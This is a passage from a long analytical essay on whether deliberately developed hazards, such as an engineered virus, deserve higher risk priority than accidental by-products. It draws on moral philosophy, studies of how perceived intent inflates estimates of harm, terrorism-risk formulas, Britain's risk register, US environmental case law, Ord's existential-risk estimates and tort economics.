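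The neighbour can toss the coin and still think killing is a serious wrong. Many people understand the rule against killing as a limit on what each person may do. Alfred broke it, and the neighbour won't break it whichever woman she saves. The claim that everyone else should try to minimize the number of killings is a separate one, and it creates a well-known puzzle. Most people think a person may not kill one innocent to stop five other killings, but it is hard to see why not if killings are so bad that preventing them takes priority.

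In *Must Consequentialists Kill?*, Kieran Setiya proposed a solution. He argued that if you should not harm one person to benefit others, you should not want anyone else to do it either. Chappell (2017) criticizes this argument in *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology*. On Chappell's reading, it works only if an ordinary killing is, as an event, roughly as bad as an accidental death, and the especially bad event is something narrower, such as killing a person as a means of preventing greater harm. Chappell thinks this is backwards, because it seems to make killing to help others worse than killing for selfish ends. After a reader suggested a different interpretation, Chappell allowed that one of the objections had probably missed something. Chappell prefers a theory on which outcomes matter because of how they affect people's welfare, and the rule against killing is a useful rule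 of thumb.

The two disagree about much, but neither position, as Chappell presents it, gives the neighbour much reason to favour Alfred's wife. In Setiya's defence of common sense, an ordinary killing and an accidental death are about equally bad, and on Chappell's theory the women's equal losses count equally. The second premise therefore looks weaker than the first, although this is a small sample of philosophers and few have addressed the question directly.

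Fault can affect who should be rescued when one of the people in danger is to blame. If Alfred had accidentally poisoned himself along with his wife, most people would want the neighbour to save her and leave him. That intuition doesn't apply to the woman who mistook the cleaning fluid for something else, or to the victims of a factory's fumes, because they wronged nobody.

Someone still inclined to favour Alfred's wife could use that preference as a tie-breaker, counting deliberate harms perhaps 1.01 times as much as accidental ones. This would decide the neighbour's case but change almost nothing on a real priority list, where estimates of expected deaths are often uncertain by a factor of two or more. A different argument applies only to governments. Because they restrict people's freedom to defend themselves by force, they might owe people special protection against violence. But governments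 also stop people from entering the factory and shutting off the solvent line, which would seem to create a similar duty to protect the factory's neighbours.

### Intent inflates estimates of damage

Most people think intentional harm is worse than accidental harm. In a review of research on moral judgment, Cushman (2015) calls this one of the oldest and most reliable findings in the field. It may reflect a considered moral view, or people may be misjudging how much damage was done. The psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske tested for such a mistake in a set of experiments published in 2013.

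Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* describes two experiments. In one, 80 people read about a chief executive whose bad investment lowered his employees' pay. Those who read that he had made the bad investment on purpose rated the harm to the employees 39% higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those who read that it was an accident. In the other, 55 people read about a river that had run dry and briefly saw an itemized list of the resulting losses, which came to $2,862. Those who had read that a man diverted the river deliberately put the total at $5,120 on average, compared with $2,753 for the comparison group.

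The river experiment is more convincing than the first in one respect, because it asked participants to estimate a sum of money, which has a correct answer. People who rate a harm "79 out of 100" may be expressing disapproval as well as a belief about its size. The psychology blog post *Making the Bad Seem Worse* (2013) reports that the gap persisted when the researchers paid participants to be accurate, and when they asked for punitive damages separately from the harm. Those results make it less likely that people were inflating the total to punish the man.

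Scientific American reports that the comparison group read about an accidental diversion, but according to the blog post they read that the rain had failed. If the blog post is right, the experiment compared a deliberate human act with a natural event, and can't show whether intent mattered or only human involvement did. The story about the chief executive avoids this problem, since the same man loses the same money in both versions. In experiments of that kind, people's wish to blame the culprit largely accounted for their higher estimates of harm. In a later paper, *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, Ames and Fiske also measured that wish by how hard and how long people persisted in blaming.

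The closest thing to an independent replication is a study of legal professionals, *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*. Judges, attorneys and people without legal training rated the severity of harms from 1 to 9 in accidental and intentional stories with matched ranges of harm. All three groups rated the intentional harms as more severe, and the effect was very large (η² = 0.51, where 1 would mean that intent explained all the variation). The judges and attorneys gave lower ratings than the untrained group to accidental harms but about the same ratings to intentional ones, so expertise didn't remove the gap and may have widened it. This suggests that experienced officials may show the same gap. Judges may have good professional reasons, though, to rate an accident as less severe.

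Good intentions can also make a harm seem smaller. In *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation*, a study of how Black and White participants judge cultural appropriation, participants rated the harm at 4.49 on average when the person responsible had bad intentions, 2.99 when the story didn't mention intentions, and 2.32 when the intentions were good. Cultural appropriation is very different from an epidemic, but if the pattern holds more widely, people might overestimate the danger of a virus made for a weapon and underestimate the danger of the same virus made for a vaccine. Both are deliberately developed hazards, so giving all such hazards the same extra weight would correct neither error.

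### What people would give to prevent a death from terrorism

Surveys about spending measure priorities more directly than ratings of harm do. In *Valuing Risks of Death from Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (2009), the economist W. Kip Viscusi asked a nationally representative sample of 1,108 Americans to choose between two policies that cost the same. One prevented deaths from terrorism, and the other prevented a different number of deaths from traffic accidents. Other choices compared natural disasters with traffic accidents. By varying the numbers, Viscusi could work out how many deaths of one kind people would trade for another.

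On average, respondents valued preventing a terrorism death almost twice as highly as preventing a death from a natural disaster, but about as highly as preventing a traffic death. Vanderbilt Law School, where Viscusi works, notes that traffic accidents pose a greater personal risk than terrorism, which may have led respondents to place a higher value on preventing traffic deaths.

It is doubtful that the first ratio measures the weight people put on intent, because they gave traffic deaths, which are mostly accidental, as much weight as terrorism deaths. People may give extra weight to intent, but the personal danger of driving may have offset it in this comparison. Or they may care more about deaths that other people cause, on purpose or not, than about deaths from storms and earthquakes. The survey results are consistent with both explanations. The terrorism questions also began with a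 reminder of the death toll on September 11, 2001, and a less dramatic opening might have produced different answers.

Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2010), in *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks*, considered how the US Department of Homeland Security should value preventing deaths from terrorism. American agencies compare the cost of a rule with the value of preventing deaths, which they calculate using the value per statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $60 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this year, they would together pay $6 million to prevent one expected death, so the value per statistical life is $6 million. Most estimates come from the extra wages that workers receive for dangerous jobs. Robinson and colleagues recommended $6.5 million in 2008 dollars, with a range of $5.1 million to $8.2 million, and concluded that the figure for terrorism might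 be higher, but at most double.

That factor can decide whether a rule seems worthwhile. Because attacks are so hard to predict, the department often calculates how much a rule would have to reduce the risk for its benefits to equal its cost. A rule that costs $650 million and has no other benefits would have to prevent 100 deaths if preventing each one is valued at $6.5 million, but only 50 if the value is $13 million.

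There is little evidence, however, for giving extra weight to intended harms. Robinson and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of how people value different risks, and only Viscusi's dealt with terrorism. They based the possible doubling on the idea that people may find terrorism more dreadful, more uncertain and less controllable than ordinary risks, but accidents can have these features too. In one of the studies, from Sweden, people valued air safety twice as highly as taxi safety.

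Another of the studies asked 145 people in Britain about several ways to die, including murder. Their values for murder, drowning and fires at home all fell between 0.8 and 1.9 times the value for a pedestrian accident. Rail accidents scored 8.7 and fires in public places 5.8. Robinson and colleagues distrust the two highest figures, because some respondents seem to have used crude rules of thumb that led to irrational answers, and an earlier British study had found a premium of at most 20% for rail accidents and fires. Still, murder didn't stand out from the accidents, which suggests that intent doesn't have a large effect of its own.

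### Should regulators follow public preferences?

The argument for following people's preferences comes from welfare economics. Robinson and colleagues explain that benefit-cost analysis assumes each person is the best judge of their own welfare. If people would pay twice as much to avoid one kind of death as another, an official who ignores this gives them less of what they want for their money.

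Ames and Fiske worry more about waste. In *Intent to Harm*, an Association for Psychological Science news article on their work, they write that policymakers sometimes spend too much on harms that feel highly intentional, such as murder and terrorism, when the data suggest that some of the money would do more good against problems like malnutrition. They suspect that intentional harms get more funding partly because people overestimate the damage. An official can correct that overestimate and still apply whatever value people put on each death.

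Viscusi's survey seems to avoid the mistake, since it stated how many lives each policy would save. The river experiment is some reason for caution, because its participants also saw the true figures and still got the total wrong. But they had to add up a list after a quick look, which leaves more room for error than reading a single number. At least part of the preference in Viscusi's survey seems likely to be genuine and to persist with better information.

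The economist Bryan Caplan thinks American counterterrorism spending is enormously wasteful. In *Viscusi on Risk Analysis of Terrorism*, he criticizes Viscusi for declining to condemn it, even though Viscusi had spent decades exposing regulations that cost far more than they were worth. Viscusi had told an interviewer that there were no very good numbers on the risk. He later sent Caplan an estimate, which Caplan published in *Viscusi Speaks*. It put the most likely number of deaths from domestic terrorism in the coming year at zero, but the mean at 50, because of the small chance of a very large attack. Caplan concluded that the country was spending more than $1 billion per life saved.

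A doubled value of $13 million would be far too low to justify the spending. But the calculation appears to use the wrong number of deaths. Viscusi forecast that terrorists would kill 50 people with the existing precautions in place. The benefit of the precautions is the number they would have killed without them, minus those 50. If the spending prevents another September 11 every few years, the cost per life is far lower than Caplan supposed, and if it prevents nothing, the cost per life is infinite. In this case, the uncertainty about how many deaths the spending prevents is much larger than any plausible premium for intent.

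The premise that people are the best judges of their own welfare also applies less well when they choose between policies that protect the public, as they did in Viscusi's survey, than when someone would pay extra to avoid being murdered. In the second case, she feels the dread and spends the money herself. But someone who wants the government to save strangers from terrorists before it saves other strangers from floods is partly expressing a moral opinion about whose deaths matter more, and she has no more authority on that question than the people in the flood's path. Her opinion needs the kind of support that the second premise was supposed to provide.

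American agencies decline to follow some preferences about risk. Richer people will pay more than poorer people to reduce their own risk of dying, and Robinson and colleagues report that the agencies know this but use one value for everyone, because they think policy should protect people equally. An official could refuse to give extra weight to deliberate harms for the same reason, since that extra weight would mean less protection for people whose deaths nobody planned. The public's fear of attacks surely matters in itself, but Robinson and colleagues suggest assessing it separately from the deaths, because the fear may not be proportional to the number of people at risk.

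## Whether deliberate hazards are more likely or more severe

The moral case for giving deliberate hazards extra weight is weak, so if the contagious virus should rank above the factory's by-product, the reason is probably that it is more likely to cause harm or would cause worse harm. There is a simple argument for both. People who set out to make something dangerous spend money on it, work around obstacles, try again when they fail and improve weak versions. Nobody does this for an unwanted by-product, which is only as poisonous as the chemistry makes it. A deliberate origin would then be evidence that a hazard is both more likely to cause harm and more severe. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a version of this argument about AI systems that people design to be malicious.

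### What a maker's aim predicts

A team's aim could be strong evidence of how dangerous its work is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 changes made to a virus for an unrelated purpose makes it spread much more easily, while 1 in 10 changes made for that purpose succeeds. An analyst who knows only that a team has altered a virus should think a large increase in contagiousness 100 times as likely if the team was trying for one. The aim is most useful when there are no measurements. If the team then tests the virus in animals, the analyst learns much less from knowing its aim, because two viruses with the same test results are about equally contagious, whatever their makers wanted.

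The gap is also smaller among hazards on a priority list. Most by-products are harmless, but the list includes only those that someone has already found dangerous. An engineered virus should therefore be compared with these rather than with the average by-product.

A maker's aim is a better guide to what happens next. Researchers who want a contagious virus may keep stocks of it, send samples to colleagues, replace stocks that are destroyed, or make a more contagious version next year. A ten-year forecast should allow for this even when today's measurements are good. The same reasoning doesn't apply to owners who merely know that a hazard is a by-product of their work.

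Effort doesn't guarantee success, however. Danzig and colleagues (2011) studied Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had money, trained scientists and several years to work, but its attempts to make weapons from botulinum toxin and anthrax both failed. The anthrax attempt failed partly because the cult used a harmless vaccine strain. The sarin attack killed 13 people, far fewer than the cult's resources and intentions would have suggested.

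People who deliberately develop a hazard know what they have, so they can guard it, but they may also have reasons to hide it. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) reports that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the facility, and it identifies 66 deaths. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The facility's staff knew far more about their hazard than factory owners know about an undiscovered by-product, but the public benefited little from that knowledge.

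Attackers adapt to defences in a way that floods don't. A burglar who finds the door locked may try the windows. This difference is important and often gets mixed into the argument, but it concerns how a hazard is used, not whether it was developed deliberately. Criminals who exploit an AI ability that nobody planned will adapt to whatever the developer does to stop them. An engineered virus that leaks from a laboratory has no attacker behind it, and although it may evolve, so can a natural virus. Adaptation is a reason to treat deliberately developed hazards differently only to the extent that somebody is likely to use them on purpose.

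### Formulas for the risk of attack

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security and its contractors needed a way to compare thousands of possible targets. They widely used this formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the chance that someone attempts a particular attack, vulnerability is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the resulting damage. If there is a 10% chance that thieves try to steal the virus, a 50% chance that they succeed, and 1,000 people would die if they did, the risk is 50 expected deaths. The formula resembles the longer version of expected harm, which multiplies the chance of an event, the chance of exposure, and the damage.

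Cox, whose later criticism of hazard rankings came up earlier, attacked this formula in 2008 in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*. One of his objections is that the three terms are often correlated, and multiplying their averages ignores this. Suppose that the freezer's lock is either faulty or sound, and the analyst thinks the two equally likely. Thieves would succeed 90% of the time against a faulty lock and 10% of the time against a sound one, so the average vulnerability is 50%. But the thieves have a friend on the staff who knows about the lock. They will make an attempt with a probability of 20% if it is faulty and won't bother if it is sound, so the average threat is 10%. The formula again gives 50 deaths. The correct figure is

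0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 90

Every average in the first calculation was right, and the answer was still too low by almost half.

Cox also objected that risks calculated this way can't be added together across targets, since attackers who find one site protected may move to another. Defenders therefore can't use the scores to decide how best to divide a budget. He thought analysts should model how attackers pursue their goals, instead of assigning a probability to an attack as if it were an equipment failure.

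Brown and Cox (2011) extended the argument in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. They argued that even an unbiased and well-calibrated expert may give misleading probabilities, because attackers act on their own information, which may be better than the expert's. The analyst in the freezer example reasonably gave each state of the lock a 50% chance, but the thieves would act on what they knew. Brown and Cox recommended choosing defences that work tolerably well across a range of attacker beliefs. This seems sensible, but it doesn't give a defender the single number needed for a ranking.

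The US National Research Council reached a similar conclusion in its *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). Its committee accepted breaking a risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence, but rejected multiplying them to estimate terrorism risk, because each affects the others. The committee was more satisfied with the department's work on natural disasters, which had better data and tested models. It also advised against combining terrorism and natural disasters in one measure of risk, which Britain's risk register tries to do.

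One alternative is adversarial risk analysis, which Ríos Insua, Ríos and Banks set out in a 2009 paper of that name. The defender writes down the attacker's decision as the attacker might see it, puts probabilities on the parts she doesn't know, and works out how often the attacker would choose to attack. For example, suppose that a thief has a 20% chance of stealing the virus and will otherwise go to prison. Call the cost of prison 1 and the value of the virus to the thief *g*. The theft is worth attempting if

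0.2 × *g* > 0.8 × 1

so *g* must be more than 4. If the defender thinks *g* could equally well be anything from 0 to 10, she should put the threat at 60%, and the chance of a successful theft at 12%. Now suppose that a better lock cuts the thief's chance of success to 10%. The theft is worthwhile only if *g* is more than 9, so the threat falls to 10% and the chance of a successful theft to 1%. An analyst who had left the threat at 60% would have expected 6%.

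This method accounts for the connection between threat and vulnerability, but its results depend on guesses about what the attacker wants. If the thief were a fanatic who didn't mind prison, the lock would not be a deterrent. The method also requires a list of the attacker's options, and a defender who leaves one out may overestimate how much the lock helps.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps attacks and accidents separate for more of the assessment. Its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), written for the security of computer systems, divides the sources of threats into adversarial, accidental, structural (such as failing equipment) and environmental. Assessors rate adversaries on their capability, intent and choice of targets, and the other three kinds only on the range of their effects. An accident has a "moderate" likelihood if it happens between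 one and ten times a year. The guide gives no frequencies for attacks, so assessors judge whether an adversary is "somewhat likely" or "highly likely" to act. Both kinds of threat then get the same five labels, so an attack and an accident marked "moderate" may not be equally likely.

These critics show that attacks are harder to estimate than accidents and that the usual formula can err in either direction, but none shows that attacks are more probable. The formula's estimate was too low in the first freezer example. It would have been too high if the thieves had learned that the lock was sound and given up.

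### Intentions behind accidents

Sorting threats into attacks and accidents can also hide the intentions that cause accidents. Busby and Bennett (2008), in *Analysing the risks of individual and collective intentionality*, asked why risk analysts pay so little attention to what people intend. They suggest that analysts who like to calculate tend to leave out what they have no data on, and a state of mind is harder to record than a temperature or a broken valve. Standard methods for estimating human error model random lapses but not wilful acts, which were central to the Chernobyl disaster. Many intentions also go unnoticed because they are so familiar; everyone at an airport knows, for instance, that an aircraft earns money only when it flies.

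Busby and Bennett used the example of the airport ramp, where crews unload, refuel and reload aircraft between flights. Some airlines want this done in 20 minutes. In an earlier study of 50 ramp workers at three British airports, Bennett and a colleague found that many admitted to not following procedures, often because of production targets. Drivers cut corners around parked aircraft to avoid waiting for another vehicle to move. They know they are breaking the rules, but they don't want a collision. In the terms used here, the extra danger is deliberate by knowledge, although any crash would be an accident.

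Deliberate lapses can be more likely than random ones to occur together. Suppose that three safety checks protect an aircraft and that workers skip each of them 10% of the time. If the lapses are independent, workers skip all three in one turnaround out of 1,000. If workers skip checks only when they are in a hurry, and then skip all of them, this happens in one turnaround out of ten. An analyst who ignored the reason for the lapses would underestimate the danger a hundredfold. Deliberate choices can therefore make harm more likely even when nobody intends harm, and analysts may find this kind of risk more easily by examining work schedules than by listing enemies.

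Busby and Bennett's method produces a table of rules, contracts and roles, with notes on how each might lead people astray. They present it as a way for an organization to understand itself. Because it doesn't put numbers on intentions, it is hard to use for ranking hazards, though it could improve the estimates that go into a ranking.

### Attacks and accidents on Britain's risk chart

Britain puts attacks and accidents on one chart. According to the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025), officials estimate the likelihood of floods and accidents using data, models and expert analysis. For attacks, they assess the intent and capability of possible attackers and the vulnerability of the targets, then combine the three into a single percentage. The government's guide to the 2026 register doesn't explain how officials now estimate the likelihood of an attack.

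In both cases the percentage is the chance that a "reasonable worst-case scenario" happens at least once in the window, which is two years for malicious risks and five for the rest. The 2025 edition justifies a common scale from 1 to 5 by saying that it allows "like-for-like comparison". As the example of an event with a steady 2% annual chance suggested, the different windows get in the way of this. If the rate of attacks is constant, the conversion is

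chance over five years = 1 − (1 − chance over two years)^(5/2)

An attack with a 4% chance over two years therefore has about a 9.7% chance over five (1 − 0.96^2.5). The same conversion applies to every band on the chart.

| Likelihood score | Chance of an accident over five years | Chance of an attack over five years, at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 51% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 12–51% |
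| 3 | 1–5% | 2.5–12% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 0.5% |

Any attack that officials give a likelihood of between about 2% and 5% would move up a column if they used the longer window applied to accidents. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), written for an earlier edition, a risk that scores 3 is roughly five times as likely as one that scores 2. That ratio holds between two accidents or between two attacks, but an accident that scores 4 is typically only about twice as likely per year as an attack that scores 3. The chart therefore understates the likelihood of attacks relative to accidents, the opposite of what one would expect if officials were exaggerating malicious risks.

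The Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*, which introduced the 2023 edition, explains that officials lengthened the assessment window for non-malicious risks to five years because they could assess those risks "with confidence over a longer timeframe", but kept the window for malicious risks at two years. The 2026 guide adds that malicious threats can change much more quickly. For example, the likelihood score for conventional attacks on infrastructure fell from 4 to 3 between the 2023 and 2025 editions. This is only weak evidence of rapid change, since the score is an average of several scenarios and officials may have learned more about them.

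Converting a two-year estimate to five years assumes that the rate of attacks stays the same, which is doubtful for the same reason the window is short. If hostile governments can change their plans in months, a two-year estimate is weak evidence about the fifth year. Officials could instead convert the five-year figures for floods and accidents to two years, which is safer because those rates are steadier. They could keep the five-year figures for planning and use the two-year ones for the chart.

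Imprecise probability phrases, as well as time windows, make comparison difficult. Officials score attacks with the help of a "yardstick" of phrases that British intelligence analysts use for probabilities. Its lowest phrase, "remote chance", covers everything from 0 to 5%, while the register splits that range into three columns. An official told that an attack is a "remote chance" still has to decide whether its probability is below 0.2% or closer to 4%. The register's charts for individual risks do show uncertainty, as lines extending from each dot.

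To assess severity, officials score impact on seven dimensions, including deaths, economic damage, disruption to essential services and behavioural impact, which covers levels of public outrage. People tend to be angrier about an attack than about an accident, so an attack that killed the same number of people could score higher on behavioural impact. Outrage is arguably worth including because it can lead to riots or reprisals. But if officials later give attacks extra priority because the public minds them more, they will have counted the same feeling twice. The overall effect may be small for the worst risks, since the 2026 guide describes the impact score as driven by the most severe consequences, which will often be deaths.

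The contagious virus could appear on this chart twice. The 2025 edition lists the accidental release of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory under accidents, with a five-year window, and biological attacks under terrorism, with a two-year window. The first entry covers any hazardous pathogen, whether researchers enhanced it or collected it from a bat. The window depends on how the virus gets out, regardless of who made it. A future pandemic from an unknown pathogen has its own entry, with a catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5–25%.

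### Terrorism in American environmental reviews

American courts have disagreed about whether some official assessments must consider attacks. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the significant environmental effects of a major project before approving it. In the early 2000s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused as a matter of policy to include terrorism in these studies. It argued, among other things, that an attack was too far removed from the natural consequences of its decisions, and that nobody could calculate its probability.

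In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), the federal appeals court for the western states rejected that policy. The case concerned spent fuel storage at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. The court pointed out that the Commission had spent years strengthening security against terrorists, which was hard to reconcile with its position that attacks were too speculative to study. An agency may also be able to assess a risk it can't express as a number.

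Three years later the appeals court that covers New Jersey disagreed. *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009) concerned a new licence for the Oyster Creek plant, which the state feared terrorists might hit with an aircraft. The court held that the law covers only effects with a reasonably close causal connection to the agency's decision. An attack lacked that connection because it would harm people only if criminals acted and the government bodies responsible for stopping them failed. The court also noted that the Commission had already studied sabotage in general terms and found that the damage would be no worse than from an accident inside the plant.

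The New Jersey ruling contains two quite different arguments. The one about causes concerns responsibility, and would exclude an attack however likely it was. An agency that ranked dangers this way would in effect give every attack a probability of zero, which makes no sense for setting priorities. The second argument is much more useful. If sabotage and an accident would damage the reactor equally, a study of the accident already shows how severe the attack would be, and only its probability is missing. (The Commission also regulates plant security separately, so leaving attacks out of an environmental review doesn't mean that nobody considers them.)

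The California ruling had less effect than its supporters may have hoped, because agencies in two cases considered attacks and then went ahead with their plans. The Commission studied an attack on the fuel store and found no significant environmental impact, and in 2011 the same court rejected a further challenge. Because of the ruling, the court also told the Department of Energy to consider terrorism at a laboratory for dangerous pathogens at Lawrence Livermore, a government research centre in California. It upheld the department's revised review in 2012, in *Tri-Valley CAREs v. Department of Energy*.

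Later changes in the law have mostly favoured agencies. In 2023 Congress amended the act to refer to "reasonably foreseeable" environmental effects, a phrase that either side could use. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a crude oil railway in Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the scope of their reviews and held that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects that a railway might encourage. An agency that leaves attacks out of its review probably has a stronger defence now than the Commission had in 2006, although the decision wasn't about terrorism and didn't settle the disagreement between the two appeals courts.

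### By-products and the largest harms

There are reasons to doubt the argument from effort, which implies that the worst harms will come from people who want to cause them. Few people want a catastrophe, while billions want food, fuel and transport, and the side effects of supplying these grow with the economy. Ending the use of leaded petrol is estimated to prevent 1.2 million premature deaths a year, far more than terrorism causes, although the makers of leaded petrol only wanted engines to run smoothly.

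In *A Typology of S-Risks* (2018), Tobias Baumann makes a related distinction among s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a vastly larger scale than anything so far. He calls an s-risk agential if someone actively wants to cause harm, for example out of sadism or hatred, or to carry out a threat. It is incidental if the suffering is a side effect of an efficient way to do something else, and natural if the suffering occurs without anyone's action. Factory farming is the obvious present-day model for the incidental kind. Farmers don't want animals to suffer, but they raise tens of billions of them a year in conditions that keep meat cheap.

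Baumann sorts harms by whether anyone wants them, which doesn't match the distinction between deliberate and side-effect hazards. The people in charge of an incidental risk may know about the suffering and be unwilling to pay to avoid it. A farming company that understands what its cages do to hens, and could replace them, has developed a hazard deliberately in the sense that it did so knowingly. The example therefore counts against the idea that the largest harms require malice, but it doesn't show that they usually come from ignorance.

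On the other side, Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors*, argue that a few people with sadistic, psychopathic or strongly narcissistic traits could do enormous damage if they gained power. They cite Hitler, Stalin and Mao as leaders who probably had such traits, and recommend research into tests for malevolence that are hard to cheat. A malevolent leader might want people to suffer, or might be reckless about wars and technologies that could kill them.

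A leader's character can make a disaster more likely even if nobody intends the deaths. The famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward killed perhaps 30 million people, far more than his political executions did. Mao wanted steel and grain, and historians still argue about how much he knew about the famine and when. For someone setting priorities, who controls a hazard may matter more than whether anyone built it to do harm.

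The philosopher Toby Ord gives the best-known estimates in *The Precipice* (2020), which covers the chance that various dangers will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He defines such a catastrophe as human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. He puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics and 1 in 30 for engineered ones, which is more than 300 times as high. He warns that each estimate could easily be off by a factor of three. Even if the first is three times too low and the second three times too high, engineered pandemics would still be about 37 times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

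If these estimates are roughly right, they strongly support the argument from effort. The first estimate rests partly on the fact that humans have survived natural diseases for about 2,000 centuries, which would be unlikely if such diseases had a high chance of wiping them out in any one century. There is no similar record for engineered pathogens, so the second estimate depends much more on Ord's judgment. It also covers both attacks and laboratory accidents, without separating the risk from each. And because Ord was estimating existential catastrophes, the ratio may not hold for smaller outbreaks. Natural viruses have repeatedly caused pandemics that killed a million people, but nobody has established that an engineered virus has done so.

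A natural virus isn't a side-effect hazard either, since it can arise without human activity. Ord's estimates for environmental damage are a closer comparison. He gave climate change, all other environmental damage, and nuclear war each a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The three therefore rank equally on his list, although only nuclear war involves weapons designed to destroy cities.

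The largest estimate is for AI whose goals conflict with human interests, at 1 in 10. Developers want AI systems to be powerful but don't want the conflicting goals, so this danger is partly deliberate and partly a side effect. How it is classified determines which group has the higher total. Without AI, the deliberate hazards (nuclear war and engineered pandemics) total about 3.4%, and the side effects (climate change and other environmental damage) total about 0.2%. Counting AI as deliberate puts the deliberate hazards ahead by 13.4% to 0.2%, while counting it as a side effect puts the side effects ahead by 10.2% to 3.4%.

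## Whether deliberate hazards are easier to stop, with a worked ranking

Estimates like Ord's give the size of a danger, but its priority also depends on tractability. Deliberately developed hazards seem more tractable, because the people developing them can choose to stop.

The argument that deliberate hazards are easier to stop has four parts. A deliberate hazard has an identifiable maker, so a regulator knows whom to talk to. The maker knows what she has made and where she keeps it. She responds to penalties, because she is already weighing up what to do and a fine makes the hazard less attractive. And avoiding the harm may require little of her, because she only has to refrain from doing something.

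Some of this is true of side effects as well. A regulator can trace a factory's pollution to its owner, whereas city smog comes from a million exhaust pipes. Hazards are easier to regulate when they have few makers, and deliberate hazards tend to have few because they take money and organized work. Deliberate hazards are also easier to stop partly by definition. A known by-product counts as deliberate here only if its maker could stop it, so someone can always stop such a hazard, though perhaps at enormous cost.

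### The economics of intentional harm

Economists who study law often judge a precaution by a test named after the American judge Learned Hand, who used it in a 1947 case. Leaving out a precaution is unreasonable if

burden of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

For example, if a $2 million filter would remove a 10% chance of a poisoning that would do $50 million of damage, the factory should fit it, because the filter costs less than the $5 million of expected damage it would prevent.

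Landes and Posner (1981), in *An Economic Theory of Intentional Torts*, applied the test to deliberate injuries (a tort is a civil wrong). As Hylton (2010) explains in *Intent in Tort Law*, they argued that the burden of avoiding such an injury is negative, because an attacker saves effort by not attacking. The harm is also likely, since he is trying to cause it. He therefore always fails the test, and a court can make him pay without asking whether he took reasonable care, which lawyers call strict liability.

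Dorsey Ellis objected in 1983 that this leaves out what the wrongdoer wanted. A thief who leaves his neighbour's car alone saves some effort but gives up the car. If he would have enjoyed the car a great deal, the burden of restraint is positive after all and could even exceed the neighbour's loss. One reply is that a gain someone can get only at another person's expense shouldn't count as a benefit to society. That seems right for theft, but it doesn't help with a hazard whose makers are producing something other people need.

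Suppose the virus project costs $5 million and the vaccine research it makes possible is worth an expected $45 million. Ending the project saves the $5 million but loses the $45 million, so the burden is $40 million. On Hand's test, the project should stop if the virus's expected harm is $60 million and continue if it is $30 million. The researchers made the virus on purpose in both cases, and this doesn't affect the answer.

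In a 1987 book, Landes and Posner restated their theory, saying that courts infer intent when harm is very likely, as with a punch on the nose, or when it would be very easy to avoid. Someone who drops bricks onto a quiet road will probably not hit anyone, but he could so easily have stopped that the law should treat a hit as intended. Hylton thinks this version escapes Ellis's objection but is still incomplete, because a starving man who steals bread after his neighbour refuses him is liable even though he might have died without it. In *An Economic Analysis of Intentional Torts*, Chien complains that Landes and Posner's model plays down the wrongdoer's state of mind and doesn't explain why its relevance depends entirely on how costly it is for the two sides to bargain.

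When an activity harms some people and benefits others, courts often demand more proof of intent. In the nineteenth-century English case *Mogul Steamship*, a group of shipowners tried to control the tea trade from China. They offered rebates to merchants who shipped only with them, and agreed to cut their rates until any outsider lost money. A firm they had excluded sued and lost, even though the group knew it was hurting its rivals. According to Hylton, courts in such cases look for facts implying that the defendant acted solely to harm the victim, because a rule based on knowledge alone would also deter useful competition.

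The theory therefore supports the claim that deliberate hazards are easy to stop only in cases like bricks on a motorway or weapons that nobody needs. It doesn't support the claim for dangerous products that are also valuable, which include much of the research and technology people argue about.

Another principle doesn't consider intent. Hylton (2024), in *Tort Theory and the Restatement, in Retrospect*, describes how Guido Calabresi, writing in 1970, wanted the law to minimize the combined cost of accidents, precautions and administration. His analysis favoured strict liability for the "cheapest cost avoider", meaning whoever could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Legal scholars didn't adopt this as a practical system because it would have required radically restructuring the law. People drawing up a priority list don't face that obstacle, and they need to answer a question close to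 Calabresi's. If a $2 million filter and a $40 million closure would avert the same harm, the filter ranks first regardless of intent.

### Penalties and secrecy

Some evidence suggests that people who harm others on purpose respond to the prospect of paying damages. In *Deterrence and Liability for Intentional Torts*, Klick and MacDonald (2020) studied American states that capped damages for non-economic losses, such as pain and suffering, and found that murder rates rise by more than 5% when states adopt caps. In a state with 400 murders a year, that would mean more than 20 extra deaths. The result is surprising, since murderers already face prison and many have little money to lose. States that adopt caps may also differ from other states in ways that affect crime. And the finding concerns people who want to hurt someone, which the virus researchers don't.

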